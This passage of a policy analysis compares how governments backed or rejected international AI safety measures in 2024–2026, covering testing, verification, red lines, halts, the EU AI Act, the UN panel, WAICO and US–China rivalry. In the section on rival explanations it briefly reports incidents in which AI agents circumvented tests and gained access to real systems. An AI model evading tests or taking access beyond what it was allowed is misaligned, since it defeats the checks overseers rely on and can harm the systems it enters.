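| Capability thresholds | Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 and the EU | No | None specified |
| Verification | The Call, which asks states to explore it | 20 | No | None specified |
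| International institution | Founding agreement of China's WAICO, July 2026; the Call, for a body that could verify | 29 at signing, later 37; 20 | WAICO's agreement creates a body but does not require work on control | Chinese training places |
| Red lines | UNESCO's recommendation, on social scoring and mass surveillance | Nearly all | No | Reviews of national readiness |
| Halt | No government text; the companies' conditional promise in Seoul | 0 | No | None |

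EU law is the main exception. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and report serious incidents, and the rules presume that a model is in this class if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. The EU's AI Office supervises these developers. The duties also apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so they cover American developers without US consent. Even binding rules can be delayed, however. According to Brookings, EU institutions in 2026 postponed separate obligations on high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

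The UN's popular measures are not firmly established. The Panel's members serve three-year terms, but governments have so far provided for only one more Dialogue, in May 2027.

Some of the most practical safety work is not based on any international text. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A presidential order in June invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and expressly ruled out a licence requirement. The Trump administration therefore accepts early access to new models as a voluntary arrangement at home but objects to it as an international duty, and rewording a UN resolution would not remove that objection.

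Small governments have also assigned staff time to AI safety. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

### The same measures in different words

A proper test of wording would compare support for the same measure under different descriptions. Diplomacy seldom provides such a comparison, because drafters who soften the wording usually soften the demand as well.

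Model testing is a typical case. Governments adopted resolution 78/265, the American text on "trustworthy" AI, without a vote, and in it they encouraged testing and incident reporting. In the Call, 20 countries asked for both in the language of control, but they also wanted testing to be mandatory and evaluations to be carried out by outsiders. A government that accepted the resolution and ignored the Call could have been avoiding the obligation, the wording or both.

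Scientific assessment is the best example of a measure that won backing after drafters reworded it. They dropped the Panel's early-warning role, and no state then forced a vote on creating the Panel. The softer wording weakened the Panel's formal role but did not stop it from later warning governments about control. The rewording did not secure lasting American support, as the vote six months later showed.

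More countries have also backed an international institution described in development language. WAICO, which China presented mainly as a source of cooperation and training, had 37 members within weeks of its founding, while 20 countries asked the UN to explore a body that could verify compliance. Wording may not explain the difference, because the two institutions would do different things. WAICO offers its members training, and nobody has proposed that it inspect Chinese data centres. Participants in a discussion that Brookings published in August also thought that WAICO lacked clear commitments, and that China had done more for capacity-building by releasing open models.

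Prohibitions offer the best evidence that wording mattered. Nearly every country accepted UNESCO's prohibitions on social scoring and mass surveillance, which the drafters justified on human rights grounds. No government signed the 2025 appeal for red lines, which was partly about losing control, though its organisers had collected signatures from individuals rather than states. But the appeal also demanded enforcement, while UNESCO's prohibitions were voluntary. In July 2026, the two Southern civil-society networks used the language of justice and development to ask for a worldwide moratorium on much the same surveillance tools that UNESCO had opposed, but the governments in Geneva did not include it in their points of convergence.

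The global fund is the clearest example of a measure that was framed in development language and still failed. The G77 backs it, but governments removed its target sum from the Compact. This suggests that development wording alone is not enough to win support for a measure.

Proposals to halt AI development have failed to win international backing under several names. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, wants every country to stop work on recursive self-improvement and to license AI developers before they build a system. In July 2026, an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts called for making a coordinated slowdown possible. More than 200 people attended, including specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Guterres used the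 gentler phrase "responsible pacing" in his last opening address to the General Assembly. "Pacing" gives governments more room than "halt", and Pakistan was willing to discuss it on conditions. The Call's signatories adopted neither word.

Talks on autonomous weapons suggest that a third vocabulary would not have solved the problem. Governments there use the language of the laws of war, and their subject is narrower than frontier AI. Yet the expert group in Geneva met for only ten days in 2025. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 is to work out elements of an agreement by consensus, and governments left open whether the result should be binding, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

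### Rival explanations

American opposition explains much of the pattern since 2025. The United States has the most computing power and most of the leading companies, so a testing rule that it rejects covers much less of the danger. Its objections have also been consistent, even though the texts and meetings it objected to used very different language. It refused to sign the Paris statement on inclusion, voted against a panel with a neutral mandate and warned the Security Council about global governance.

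This explanation fits earlier years less well. Biden's government accepted the warning about control and required some developers to share test results, yet the resolution it sponsored only encouraged testing. The United States also cannot stop other countries from acting. The Panel exists despite its vote, and any of the 20 signatories of the Call could require testing for models sold in its own market.

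Rivalry between the United States and China explains which measures they will accept. A threshold that stops training could end the leading country's advantage, while an alert about an accident doesn't reduce either country's capability. Trump agreed to the alert channel in September but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries had still not resolved their disputes over AI chips and export controls when they met in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance reported that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

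Rivalry also divides other countries' attention. Besides WAICO, governments can join Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals, which had 24 signatories by late June 2026. At Pax Silica's second summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth, so the United States evidently accepts growth language in a group it leads.

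Company interests may explain some of the evidence. Executives asked the Security Council for common tests and incident disclosure, which large developers can manage more easily than small ones. In Seoul, companies kept the right to set their own thresholds, and in Paris they accepted standards from national authorities rather than an international body. But several chief executives publicly called for slower development in September 2026, and governments still did not agree to it, though the executives' companies may not have lobbied for the same thing in private.

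Cost matters most for the measures that developing countries want, such as the fund. Governments can find money when they expect a commercial or strategic return. In July 2026 the US State Department offered between 1 million and 50 million dollars for each of three projects under Pax Silica, to build a system that speeds up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals. Cost cannot explain the absence of red lines, because writing them down takes little money.

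Rich and poor countries both worry about sovereignty. American officials reject UN authority over AI, India defends its right to build its own models, and Pakistan fears that others will use a slowdown to restrict access. In November 2026 Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a statement on digital sovereignty because they rely on too few providers, a complaint the G77 would recognise. Inspection affects sovereignty more directly than training or research does. This is probably why even the Call's signatories, who were willing to say "mandatory" to companies, asked states only to "explore" an institution with the power to verify.

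The 2026 incidents best explain the timing. The Call's signatories cited agents that had circumvented tests and gained access to real systems, and the US–China channel was designed to deal with incidents. Estonia is a useful comparison because its government took part in two very different texts. Its ambassador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue, whose summary of 8 September listed no point of agreement on loss of control. Thirteen days later, Estonia's prime minister signed the Call. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, before either text appeared, so new information cannot fully explain the difference. The ambassador had to summarise what 163 delegations could accept, while the prime minister was speaking for one country.

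Existing groundwork, rather than the incidents, explains why governments chose testing and reporting over stronger measures. Both had been on the agenda since Bletchley, and governments could build on national institutes, company promises and earlier texts. Verification had no comparable preparation, and the proposals for a halt came from campaigners and scholars. A government that wanted to respond within weeks of a break-in could endorse a demand for testing much more easily than a treaty that nobody had negotiated.
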